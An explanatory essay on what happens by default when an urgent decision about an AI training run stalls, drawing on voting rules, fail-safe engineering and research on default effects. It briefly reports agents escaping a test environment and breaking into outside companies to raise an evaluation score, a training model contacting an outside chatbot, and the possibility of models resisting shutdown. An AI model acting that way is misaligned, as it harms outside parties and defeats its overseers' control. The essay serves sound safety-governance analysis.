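# Default outcomes when an urgent AI decision stalls

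## What happens when nobody decides

A default outcome is what happens to an activity if nobody makes a valid decision about it in time. Most defaults are routine, such as a lease renewing or a meeting moving to next week. They matter more in artificial intelligence (AI), where a company can spend weeks training a single model on thousands of computers, and the training continues while people argue about whether it should.

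At a hypothetical company, a five-person safety committee must decide by 5 p.m. on Friday whether a training run may continue. Two members vote to stop it, two vote to let it continue, and nobody can reach the fifth, who is on a long flight. The run continues over the weekend because no rule requires it to stop. By 9 a.m. on Monday it has gone on for another 64 hours, though only two of the five members voted for that.

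### Stalls, defaults and reversion points

The committee's decision stalled, meaning that it was due and nobody made it. The vote itself had a clear result, because under the ordinary rules of meetings a motion needs more than half of the votes, so a tied motion fails. In *Tie Vote Fails*, Macfarlane works through nearly the same numbers for a school board of five, with two in favour, two against and one abstaining.

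But when a motion to stop fails, the group still hasn't decided to continue. *Deadlock in a School Board*, a question-and-answer exchange, describes a board split three to three over when its search for a new superintendent should end. Defeating one timetable doesn't put the other into force, because a motion for the other would also tie and fail.

So the run continued because it was already under way, not because of the vote. Had the company required fresh permission every Friday, the same two-two split would have stopped it. In November 2026, OpenAI built a system in which work stops unless it is authorised. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a service named Control Room that must authorise every request a research job makes for output from a model. If Control Room breaks down, all such requests fail, so the work stops until somebody repairs the service.

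Political scientists call the default the reversion point. The term goes back to Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which studies public spending votes where an official makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, a "reversion rule" sets what the community spends instead, which might be last year's amount or nothing. Ryan and Minkoff's *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process* describes the "extreme reversion point" of spending bills in the United States, where money runs out if no bill passes.

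For an urgent decision, it is better to count whatever happens when nobody decides as the default, even if nobody planned it. At 5:01 on Friday the run is either going or it isn't, and a committee most needs to foresee the outcome that nobody would have picked. Louk and Gamage (2015), in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, use the word more narrowly. They point out that in nearly every area of law the old rule stays in force when legislators fail to agree, whereas a missing budget shuts the government down, which they treat as the absence of a default. One of their examples is a six-day shutdown in New Jersey in 2006 that cost the state at least $3.3 million a day in lost gambling and lottery revenue. They grant in a footnote that the shutdown itself could be called the default, but the narrower usage suits their argument for a fall-back that people can live with.

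"Status quo" is a poor substitute for either term because the committee's run has two of them. If the rules stay the same, the run continues and the model changes by the hour. Keeping the model the same requires stopping the run. On Friday, both camps could therefore claim that they only wanted to keep things as they were.

Defaults also shape decisions that people make on time. Suppose the fifth member lands early and holds the deciding vote. She thinks three more days of training would be right, and she minds a day too many as much as a day too few. The chair alone writes the proposal, and he wants the longest run he can get. If the run would stop at once after a failed vote, she will accept up to six days, because six is as far from her ideal as zero. If it would continue for two more days instead, she will accept at most four. In general, if her ideal is *m* days and the default is *r*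 days, where *r* is below *m*, the longest run she will approve is 2*m* − *r*.

The stricter default produces the longer run. Romer and Rosenthal prove a general version of this for budgets, showing that when the fall-back is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the amount that an expenditure-maximising official can get approved, and often raises it. The effect depends on who writes the proposal. If the proposer wants to stop and the fall-back is ten more days, the fifth member will vote for an immediate halt, because their preferred three days is closer to zero than to ten. The proof assumes a single vote, full turnout and a proposer who knows what every voter wants. Real committees break all of these conditions, so the model's exact numbers should not be applied to them, but it does give a reason to doubt that a default to stop will always mean less training.

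### Five kinds of stall

A decision can fail to arrive for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Stall | How it would look in the committee | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Two votes to stop, two to go on | A changed vote, another voter or a tie-breaking rule |
| Veto | Four want to stop, but the head of research must agree and refuses | Her consent, or a rule that lets the others override her |
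| Absent decision-maker | Only the chair may order a stop, and nobody can find him | His return, or a deputy with the power to act |
| Inconclusive evidence | All five attend, and none thinks the tests settle whether the model is dangerous | Better tests, or a rule about which way doubt counts |
| Deliberate delay | A member who likes the default asks for one more review every week | A deadline he can't move, or a default he likes less |

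In the invented case, the vote is tied only because someone is missing. Phoning round to find her may not help. According to Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a board that collects its members' approval one by one has not validly approved anything, because no meeting took place. Conference calls and proxy votes count only if the bylaws allow them. An organisation's own written rules override these, but someone has to write them before the Friday in question.

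Inconclusive evidence is harder to resolve, because another voter adds an opinion but no new facts, and waiting may not produce any either. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. Two weeks later, another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. A committee that waits for clear evidence may therefore never reach a decision.

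Deliberate delay can look just like honest doubt, since in both cases somebody asks for another test, but the deliberate delayer gains from the wait. *Policy Decay* (2024) describes a legislative version. When a law stays the same while the world around it changes, the need for a fix grows, and an opposition that blocks one today may hope to write its own after it takes power. A committee member who wants a training run to finish has a simpler reason to delay, because the training continues during the review.

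Events sometimes force vetoes to end. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may agree on international rules for AI only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. They don't recommend waiting for one, and want states to write down in advance which conditions would trigger emergency powers so that officials don't have to start that argument during the emergency.

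### What a default is not

A default determines what happens until someone makes a decision, and it is separate from the threshold of evidence for acting. Suppose the company's policy is to stop any run if tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. That policy doesn't settle whether the run should continue if the tests are half finished on a Friday. If the company combines a very cautious threshold with a permissive default, a single credible warning is enough to stop the run, but the run will continue if nobody reads the warning over the weekend.

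Having the authority to decide is also separate from controlling what happens when nobody decides. The chief executive may have an undisputed right to halt the run but be asleep when the decision is needed. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the official has a monopoly on proposals but doesn't control the fall-back, which the law generally sets. Whoever wrote the fall-back years ago influences the result without taking part in the decision.

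The default may not be the best option, but people tend to assume it is. *Default option/setting*, a short reference entry on the psychology, notes that when choices are difficult, people may take a default as a recommendation. On Monday morning the committee could easily treat 64 uneventful hours as a sign that continuing had been sensible, when the weekend had shown only that no rule prevented it. A good default is the one that does the least harm across all the Fridays when the committee fails to decide, even though it will sometimes be the wrong choice for a particular Friday.

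### How a model gets made, and why weeks matter

A large AI model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns its basic abilities from an enormous body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that this is the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. During and after training, developers evaluate the model by testing what it can do and how it behaves. Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. Public release, if it happens, gives customers access to the model.

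Models can reach outside systems during testing and training, so holding back a release does not by itself remove the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. They did so to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September a model still in training contacted an outside chatbot through the internet's address system, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

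Using AI internally also speeds up AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's findings that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves much less weight than the benchmark trend. Three unreleased models had finished training between July and October. At that rate, if a company's committee takes six weeks to rule on a model, the company may already have replaced that model.

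In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is a company describing its own sacrifice, but with gaps that small, a stalled decision has a downside under either default. The company loses ground to rivals if it stops, and may spend the same weeks making a dangerous model more capable if it continues.

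### Training, deployment and escalation

When a decision about a training run stalls, the default depends on whether the run has started. A run that nobody has approved normally doesn't begin, while a run in progress normally continues. The same split in a committee can therefore prevent a run if the committee meets a week before launch, or let it continue if the committee meets a week after.

A deployment decision determines who may use a model, inside or outside the company. A model stays unreleased unless somebody decides to make it public. Once customers depend on it, it stays available until somebody withdraws it. The default is less clear for internal deployment, because the model is already on the company's computers and a few researchers can start using it without a formal launch.

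Anthropic's announcement in November handled these matters separately and paused only some of the company's work. Besides the delay to pretraining, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model to research future ones. UA.News adds that safety and security work may go ahead during those 14 days, and that smaller-scale internal research never stopped.

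An escalation choice is a decision to pass a matter to a higher or outside authority, or to respond with more force. The two acts have little in common. Informing an authority adds someone else who can decide or stall, but leaves the activity unchanged. Force changes the activity, as when an engineer cuts off the computers or a court orders the company to stop. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for both, with diplomatic back-channels and better information-sharing for the first and shutdown protocols for the second. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with the hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which only passes on information. OpenAI met both kinds of escalation at around the same time in late 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company gave four outside organisations access to its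 internal systems so that they could assess and report on its safety, and that California sued it.

Informing people is usually less disruptive than stopping a training run, though it can also do harm. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster, and a frightened committee member who tells too many people could have the same effect. Still, the bar for telling the board can be much lower than the bar for stopping a run. In the invented case, neither stopping nor continuing had a majority, but all four members present could have voted that Friday to tell the board they were stuck.

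## Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-deadly designs

Engineers face a version of the committee's problem whenever they build a machine that could hurt somebody. Sooner or later a cable will snap or an operator will faint, and the machine will do something whether or not anyone planned for it. Engineers try to choose that response in advance, and their choices fall into three broad types of design.

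A fail-safe design responds to a failure by putting the machine into a safe state, which is a condition it can reach and stay in without causing serious harm. This usually means stopping the machine. A fail-operational design keeps the machine working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. A fail-deadly design triggers a destructive response when command fails, so that an enemy gains nothing by killing the commanders. It is used mainly in nuclear deterrence.

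Security engineers say that a barrier such as a lock or password "fails open" if it lets people or data through when it breaks, and "fails closed" if it keeps them out. Which is safer depends on the danger. An electric door that unlocks in a power cut lets people escape from a fire, but it also admits a burglar who has cut the power. OpenAI's Control Room is a barrier that fails closed.

### What a safe stop requires

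Fail-safe design works only if a safe state exists and the machine can reach it in time and stay there until somebody has dealt with the problem. When a decision stalls, the last requirement is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows how long the stall will last.

Train air brakes are a fail-safe design. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each carriage has its own small tank of air. Pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off. If a hose bursts or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure drops, a valve opens on each carriage, and the air in its tank pushes the brakes on. Nobody has to notice the fault or decide anything. If the brakes instead needed pressure from the pipe to engage, they would work just as well on an ordinary day, but a burst hose would leave the train unable to stop.

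A stopped train is safe only if the next train doesn't run into it, so signals also have to show stop when they fail. In the traditional design, a cable holds the signal's arm up to show that the line is clear. If the cable breaks, the arm falls to the stop position under its own weight.

Even for a train, stopping with the brakes on isn't always a lasting or safe state. The air that holds the brakes on leaks slowly out of the tanks, so a crew that leaves a train on a slope also sets the handbrakes. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually safer to drive out than to stop.

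### A reactor that has stopped but still needs cooling

A nuclear reactor also has a fast and reliable way to stop. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and if the power fails, the rods drop in and end the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat, however, because fission leaves radioactive fragments whose decay cannot be stopped. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this decay heat is typically about 7% of the reactor's earlier power just after shutdown and may fall to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day.

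*Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines Kernreaktors* (2011), a briefing from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, estimates the decay heat at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. These are its figures for Unit 1, the smallest of the three reactors running when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| At shutdown | 6.60% | 92.0 |
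| 1 minute | 3.21% | 44.7 |
| 14 minutes | 1.73% | 24.1 |
| 44 minutes | 1.37% | 19.1 |
| About 5 hours | 0.92% | 12.8 |
| About 17 hours | 0.73% | 10.1 |
| About 3 weeks | 0.37% | 5.2 |
| 1 year | 0.21% | 2.9 |

A reactor's heat falls steeply after shutdown and then very slowly, so the reactor needs cooling for months. *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013), by the plant's owner, TEPCO, describes how that cooling failed. When the earthquake struck, the three running reactors shut down as designed. The earthquake also cut the outside power supply, so diesel generators started and ran the cooling equipment. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the area around Units 1 to 4 to between 11.5 and 15.5 metres above sea level. TEPCO had prepared for 6.1 metres. The water disabled the generators and most of the batteries.

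Unit 1 was then still producing about 19 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away a tonne of water roughly every two minutes. As the water level fell, the exposed fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, then melted. The same later happened in Units 2 and 3. Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives the same sequence as TEPCO, which has an interest in stressing that the shutdown itself worked.

Unit 1 also had an isolation condenser, which draws steam from the reactor, condenses it and returns the water without pumps. Isolation valves on its pipes can seal the reactor off if a pipe breaks. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that two of these valves were built to shut automatically on a loss of power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the isolation valves closed almost completely after the flood and that the condenser did not work from then on.

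Closing the valves would have been the safe response to a broken pipe, but at Fukushima it cut off cooling that the reactor badly needed. The book chapter *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in those circumstances. A part can be fail-safe against the accident its designer had in mind and make a different accident worse. The same could happen at an AI company whose systems automatically lock every account when they detect an intruder. If the locked-out staff include the engineers who know how to stop a runaway agent, the lock protects the company from the intruder but keeps those engineers from stopping the agent.

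### Aircraft and redundancy

The safe state for an aircraft is on the ground, and it has to keep working until it lands. Designers therefore build in redundancy by fitting more than one of anything the flight depends on. Engines have separate fuel feeds, so that one blockage can't stop them all. Three computers may perform the same calculation, and if one result differs, the system uses the result the other two agree on.

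Three computers can be much more reliable than one. If each has a probability *p* of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. After one computer fails, a disagreement between the other two still reveals a fault, but not which of them is wrong. A common design responds to that disagreement by switching off the automatic system, which can fail safe because the pilot can take over.

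The calculated reliability of backup systems depends on their failures being independent, and at Fukushima they weren't. The diesel generators could cover for one another in an ordinary breakdown, but one wave flooded nearly all of them. Only Unit 6 still had generator power, which also saved neighbouring Unit 5. Similarly, if an AI company assigns three models to check a fourth but trained all four on similar data, they may all miss the same things.

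Pilots landing on an aircraft carrier also favor staying airborne. They open the throttle fully at touchdown so that, if the wires on the deck fail to catch the plane, it is going fast enough to take off again.

### Driverless cars and the minimal risk condition

A car falls between a train and a plane. It can stop within seconds almost anywhere, but nothing then keeps other traffic away from it. The driverless-car industry calls a suitable fall-back a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates how safe the condition is. It is only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and the standard that defines it states that safety is outside its scope. Two incidents in San Francisco show how such a stop can go wrong.

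On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the American road-safety regulator, explains that the software mistook the collision for a side impact and so ordered the car to pull over. The recall covered 950 copies of the driving system. Cruise told the regulator that the updated software would have kept the car where it was.

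An engineering review commissioned by Cruise identified no hardware or software failure. The car carried out a manoeuvre that its designers had intended for a different kind of collision. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suggests that the designers may have wanted cars off the road quickly because earlier Cruise cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. He also warns readers to assume that the company's reports describe events as favourably as possible. Even in that version of events, the car had stopped, which was an acceptable safe state, and then moved to look for a better one. A machine needs to know its current situation before it can move safely to another, and an accident may leave it without that knowledge.

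Cars run by Waymo, another driverless-taxi company, had the opposite trouble on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune reports that some stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo eventually suspended service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

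Stopping to ask staff for help is a good default when one car can't decide what to do on a normal day, but it fails when every car needs help at once, because requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In an invented example, staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 100 a minute arrive. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait another 15 minutes for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, so the event that made cars need help could make help harder to reach.

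The stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which suggests that clearing the jam may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Axios puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 and warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency crews in an earthquake or fire. Waymo published no count of the cars that stalled in this incident, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

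Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That makes sense for a blackout, but it also moves the default from waiting towards acting, and the Cruise car acted decisively after misreading a crash. Cars that stay still will sometimes block an ambulance, and with existing sensors and staff, designers can usually make this rarer only by accepting that more cars will move when they should have stayed put. Better sensors and quicker human help can reduce both errors.

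### What remains when AI work stops

A training run is the AI activity most like the train. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are files that record the model's state so that training can resume from there. Operators can stop a run within minutes and lose only the work since the last checkpoint. The files have no equivalent of decay heat, so they can stay on a disk for a weekend or a year while a committee decides.

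The checkpoint stays safe only if the company protects it. A thief could copy the files, and an employee who hasn't heard about the halt could load them and run the model. Stopping the run also doesn't stop earlier copies of the model that people are already using. If the model had access to outside systems during training, stopping the run doesn't undo what it did there. For example, no checkpoint could retract the messages that the OpenAI model had already sent to an outside chatbot in September.

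A developer can withdraw a public model just as quickly when the model runs on the developer's own computers. Once the developer stops answering requests, nobody can misuse the model through that service, but everyone who relied on it has to work without it. This is a nuisance for somebody drafting emails. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages may be closer to the aircraft's position, especially if it no longer has enough staff to sort them by hand. The developer could add redundancy by keeping an older model ready to take over.

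A developer can't bring about a safe state by withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded, because their copies will keep working. So before a company publishes a model's files, it has to decide whether it might one day need to recall the model.

Halting an agent mid-task is the hardest of these cases because the result depends on when it stops. For example, an agent might be moving customer records to a new database in batches. If it stops between batches, every record is safe in one database or the other, but if it stops after deleting a batch from the old database and before the new one has saved its copy, those records are lost. Similarly, an agent that turns off a firewall to install an update and halts before turning it back on leaves the network exposed.

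Databases can prevent some of this damage by grouping steps into a transaction, which either finishes completely or makes no changes. A transaction cannot undo a sent email, and a payment may be hard to recover. For such tasks, a company can at least put the irreversible step last, so that most interruptions come before it.

If a company halts an agent because it may be misbehaving, it is safer to cut off the agent's access at once and have a person or a separate program repair what it left half-done. Somebody has to write that program and practise using it beforehand. Letting the agent tidy up before it stops, much as the Cruise car tried to pull over, gives a suspect agent extra time and access. There is also a separate risk that a model might resist being stopped. Letting the agent tidy up may be reasonable if the halt is for maintenance.

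Scale makes this harder. An agent that pauses to ask a person for approval is like a single Waymo car at a dark junction, but a thousand agents that meet the same fault in the same minute will all ask at once. To clear the queue, the people answering may start approving requests without reading them.

### Between full operation and full stop

Many machines have degraded modes, in which they keep working with less speed, power or freedom. A car on a small spare wheel can still reach a garage if the driver goes slowly. Degraded modes are useful when full operation is too dangerous but stopping is also dangerous.

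The Cruise car had such a mode, and it probably spared the pedestrian worse injuries. Her body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel began to spin, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software detected the slip and entered a degraded mode. Otherwise, Koopman recounts, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software responded to the abnormal movement without having recognised that anyone was under the car. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, where an operator may notice that a model is behaving oddly long before anyone can explain why.

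The same episode shows that labels can mislead. The engineering review described the mode as triggering an "immediate stop", but Koopman found that it slowed the car gradually, and the car took another three seconds to come to rest. A company whose control panel has a "pause" button should press it during a rehearsal and time how long the system takes to pause.

AI developers could use degraded modes for each of the three activities, though every one of them leaves some risk in place.

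| Activity | Possible degraded mode | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Training continues without internet access or outside tools | The model still becomes more capable |
| Public model | Existing customers keep a version without the riskiest functions, and nobody new can join | Existing customers can misuse what is left |
| Agents | Agents can read files but can't change anything or send messages | Agents may read secrets, and half-finished work stays unfinished |

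Anthropic's measures of November 2026 amount to a degraded mode for a whole company. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run but continued smaller research and safety work. Such a mode is easier to sustain than a complete shutdown because most people still have work to do, but this may also make it hard for outsiders to tell how much has stopped.

A committee already split over stopping may find it even harder to agree on a mode devised that day, so it would do better to choose a default in advance. In the invented case, a standing rule could have cut the run's outside connections at 5 p.m. on Friday and stopped it at a checkpoint at midnight if there was still no decision. The company would have lost at most 57 hours of training by Monday morning and could have resumed from the saved files as soon as the fifth member landed and voted.

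## Why people leave a default in place

A standing rule like that one controls the run only until the committee votes. The committee can overrule it once all five members are present, but people who are free to change a default often leave it in place, even when they would have chosen something else if there had been no default. Psychologists use several terms for this.

The default effect is the extra support an option gets when people receive it unless they choose otherwise. Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of things because it is current. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. These usually favour the same option. But suppose a training run will stop at midnight unless the committee renews its permission. Status quo bias would lead a member to sign the renewal, since the run is already going.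 Omission bias would make her reluctant to sign, because her signature would help cause any harm the model later did. The default effect is the observed result that more runs stop under such a rule, whatever the reason.

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) mention experiments they designed to separate a bias toward inaction from a bias toward the status quo. In these experiments, things would change unless people acted to prevent it. People's answers depended on whether they had to act, not on whether things stayed the same. If committees behave the same way, our member is more likely to let the permission lapse.

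### Keeping what is already there

The classic experiments on status quo bias were classroom questionnaires that Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave to 486 students, mostly in the first year of a business degree (*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, 1988). In one question, some students read that they had inherited money and could choose among several investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing.

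Most options drew their largest share of students when they were already in place. If a share *n* of students chose an option when nothing was in place, roughly 0.17 + 0.83*n* chose it when it was the status quo, and 0.83*n* chose it when another option was. Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59% to 41% in favour of the existing one. With four, the existing one would get about 38% and each of the others about 21%. So a committee that keeps adding alternatives to the agenda may be helping the default.

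Nobody paid the students or held them to their answers. Researchers who later reran four of the problems found clear support for the bias in three, but not in a choice of car colour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real health insurance decisions at Harvard University, where only about 3% of staff changed plan in a typical year. Among staff aged 32 to 41, 33% of long-standing members had the oldest plan, compared with 12% of recent joiners. Some may have had good reason to stay, because the old plan let people choose their own doctor and leaving it could mean losing that doctor.

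### Pensions and organ donation

Pension enrolment provides stronger evidence because it involves real money. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Anyone could opt out. After 3 to 15 months' service, 37% of staff hired in the year before the change had joined, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it.

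The default also held some people back from choosing another rate. The company set the automatic contribution at 3% of pay, and 76% of the automatically enrolled savers contributed at that rate, compared with about 10% of savers hired earlier. Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12% of the new staff would probably have joined anyway at a different rate. They attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the 3% as advice from the company.

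The effect on enrolment has held up. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that automatic enrolment raised participation in British workplace savings schemes by 48 percentage points in two experiments, measured after nine months in one and after 18 months of employment in the other. The effect on wealth is much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined automatic saving policies at nine American companies. They estimated an average rise in saving of 2.6% of income using the approach of early research, but only 0.6% after allowing for people who changed jobs, withdrew the money, opted out of later increases or would have started saving anyway.

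People do move away from defaults given years, but an urgent decision doesn't allow that long, and time pressure seems to make defaults stronger. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) challenges earlier descriptions of default effects as "law-like". In its four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, defaults helped the desired option more when people had little time. When people had longer to decide, the advantage was trivial or absent. If this applies to AI companies, a committee that meets at 4:45 on Friday is more likely to accept its default than one that meets on Thursday morning.

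Organ donation is the most famous example of a default effect, though people often overstate it. Some European countries treat everyone as a potential donor unless they object, while others require people to sign up. A widely taught comparison from 2003 found consent rates of about 86% to almost 100% in the opt-out countries and 4% to 28% in the opt-in countries. In an online experiment with 161 people, 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default, which suggests that the opt-in rule put off people who were willing.

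Actual donations differed far less. After allowing for hospital capacity, education and religion, the same research estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it. Families can object, and hospitals may lack the staff to carry out transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many. An AI company's rule that training stops by default could likewise achieve little if nobody has the means to stop training at midnight.

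### How large is the effect on average?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. But the results varied widely. Ten of the 58 showed no clear effect, and two showed a significant drop in uptake. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

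Published averages can mislead if journals reject studies that find no effect. In 2022, researchers publicly disputed how much this had distorted the evidence on "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for missing studies and got a negligible 0.04.

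That average mixes defaults with reminders, labels and much else, so it is a poor guide to defaults alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, these had large effects, but they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. The pension findings are more reliable than either average because they come from the records of whole groups of employees. In a new setting such as an AI safety committee, it's reasonable to expect a default to have some effect, but not to predict how large it will be.

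### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Ritov and Baron's vaccination experiments are the best-known tests of omission bias. The researchers asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that prevents it but has fatal side effects. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate that a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Anyone who only wanted to minimise deaths should have accepted 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

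The scale makes this look worse than it is, because a careless answer could easily be too low but could hardly be too high. A more informative second version of the question specified that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. In this version, 47% of the students accepted the maximum risk, 68% tolerated more risk than before, and 4% tolerated less. Much of the original reluctance therefore seems to come from the thought of killing a child who would otherwise have lived. But about half the students still stopped short of the maximum, so omission bias can't explain everything.

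Missing information made people even less willing to act. In a later experiment, students read that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, but that no test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, yet the average vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4 in 10,000. Reading that some children were especially vulnerable to the disease, again with no test to identify them, made no clear difference. This could matter a great deal for AI, where information is nearly always missing. A committee may hesitate to order an emergency stop if it hears "we don't know what an emergency stop will do to our customers." Hearing "we don't know what the model will learn this weekend" may have less effect, though it is equally true, because it concerns the result of doing nothing.

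*Omission bias in vaccination decisions* argues that research has not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. The wider evidence moderately supports omission bias. Yeung and colleagues (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. A committee member might therefore be willing to order a halt but expect others to blame her if it goes badly.

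The bias also depends on the person and the outcome. *Protected values and omission bias* (Baron) found that it was stronger in people who hold a value they refuse to trade off against anything else. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov) found that people judged an action more harshly than an omission when the action led to the worse outcome, but that the gap shrank or reversed when the action led to the better one.

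### When people would rather do something

Football goalkeepers tend to err in the other direction. In the 286 penalty kicks that Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) analysed, the goalkeeper dived left or right about 94% of the time. Goalkeepers saved about a third of the kicks when they stayed in the centre and about 13% when they dived. The researchers called this action bias, a preference for acting even when doing nothing would work better. The save rate for staying in the centre comes from only about 18 kicks, and kickers would soon aim elsewhere if goalkeepers stopped diving. Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible. Everyone expects a goalkeeper to dive, so one who stands still and concedes a goal looks as if he didn't try.

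Whether people are biased toward action or inaction may depend on which one they expect in the situation. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) gave people stories about football coaches whose teams lost. If the team had also lost its previous match, readers thought a coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret than one who had changed the players. If the team had won that match, they thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret.

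After an accident, the public expects an AI company to do something, just as it expects a coach to do something after a defeat. After a quiet month, the company's executives may worry more about having to justify an interruption, but neither pressure is evidence of how dangerous the model is.

### Committees and officials

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals rather than committees. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that organisations put extra pressure on people to keep the status quo, but they offer no data. Voting could also magnify a bias. If five members vote independently and each has a 59% chance of backing the status quo, as with two otherwise equally popular options, the chance that at least three back it is about 67%. Real members talk before they vote, so they may correct one another's mistakes or all follow the chair.

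The evidence about responsibility is mixed. Ritov and Baron's students, who had no job at stake, gave much the same answers when choosing for their own child as when judging a law for all children. But Ritov and Baron also cite earlier work in which people favoured action when the decision-maker was in a position of responsibility.

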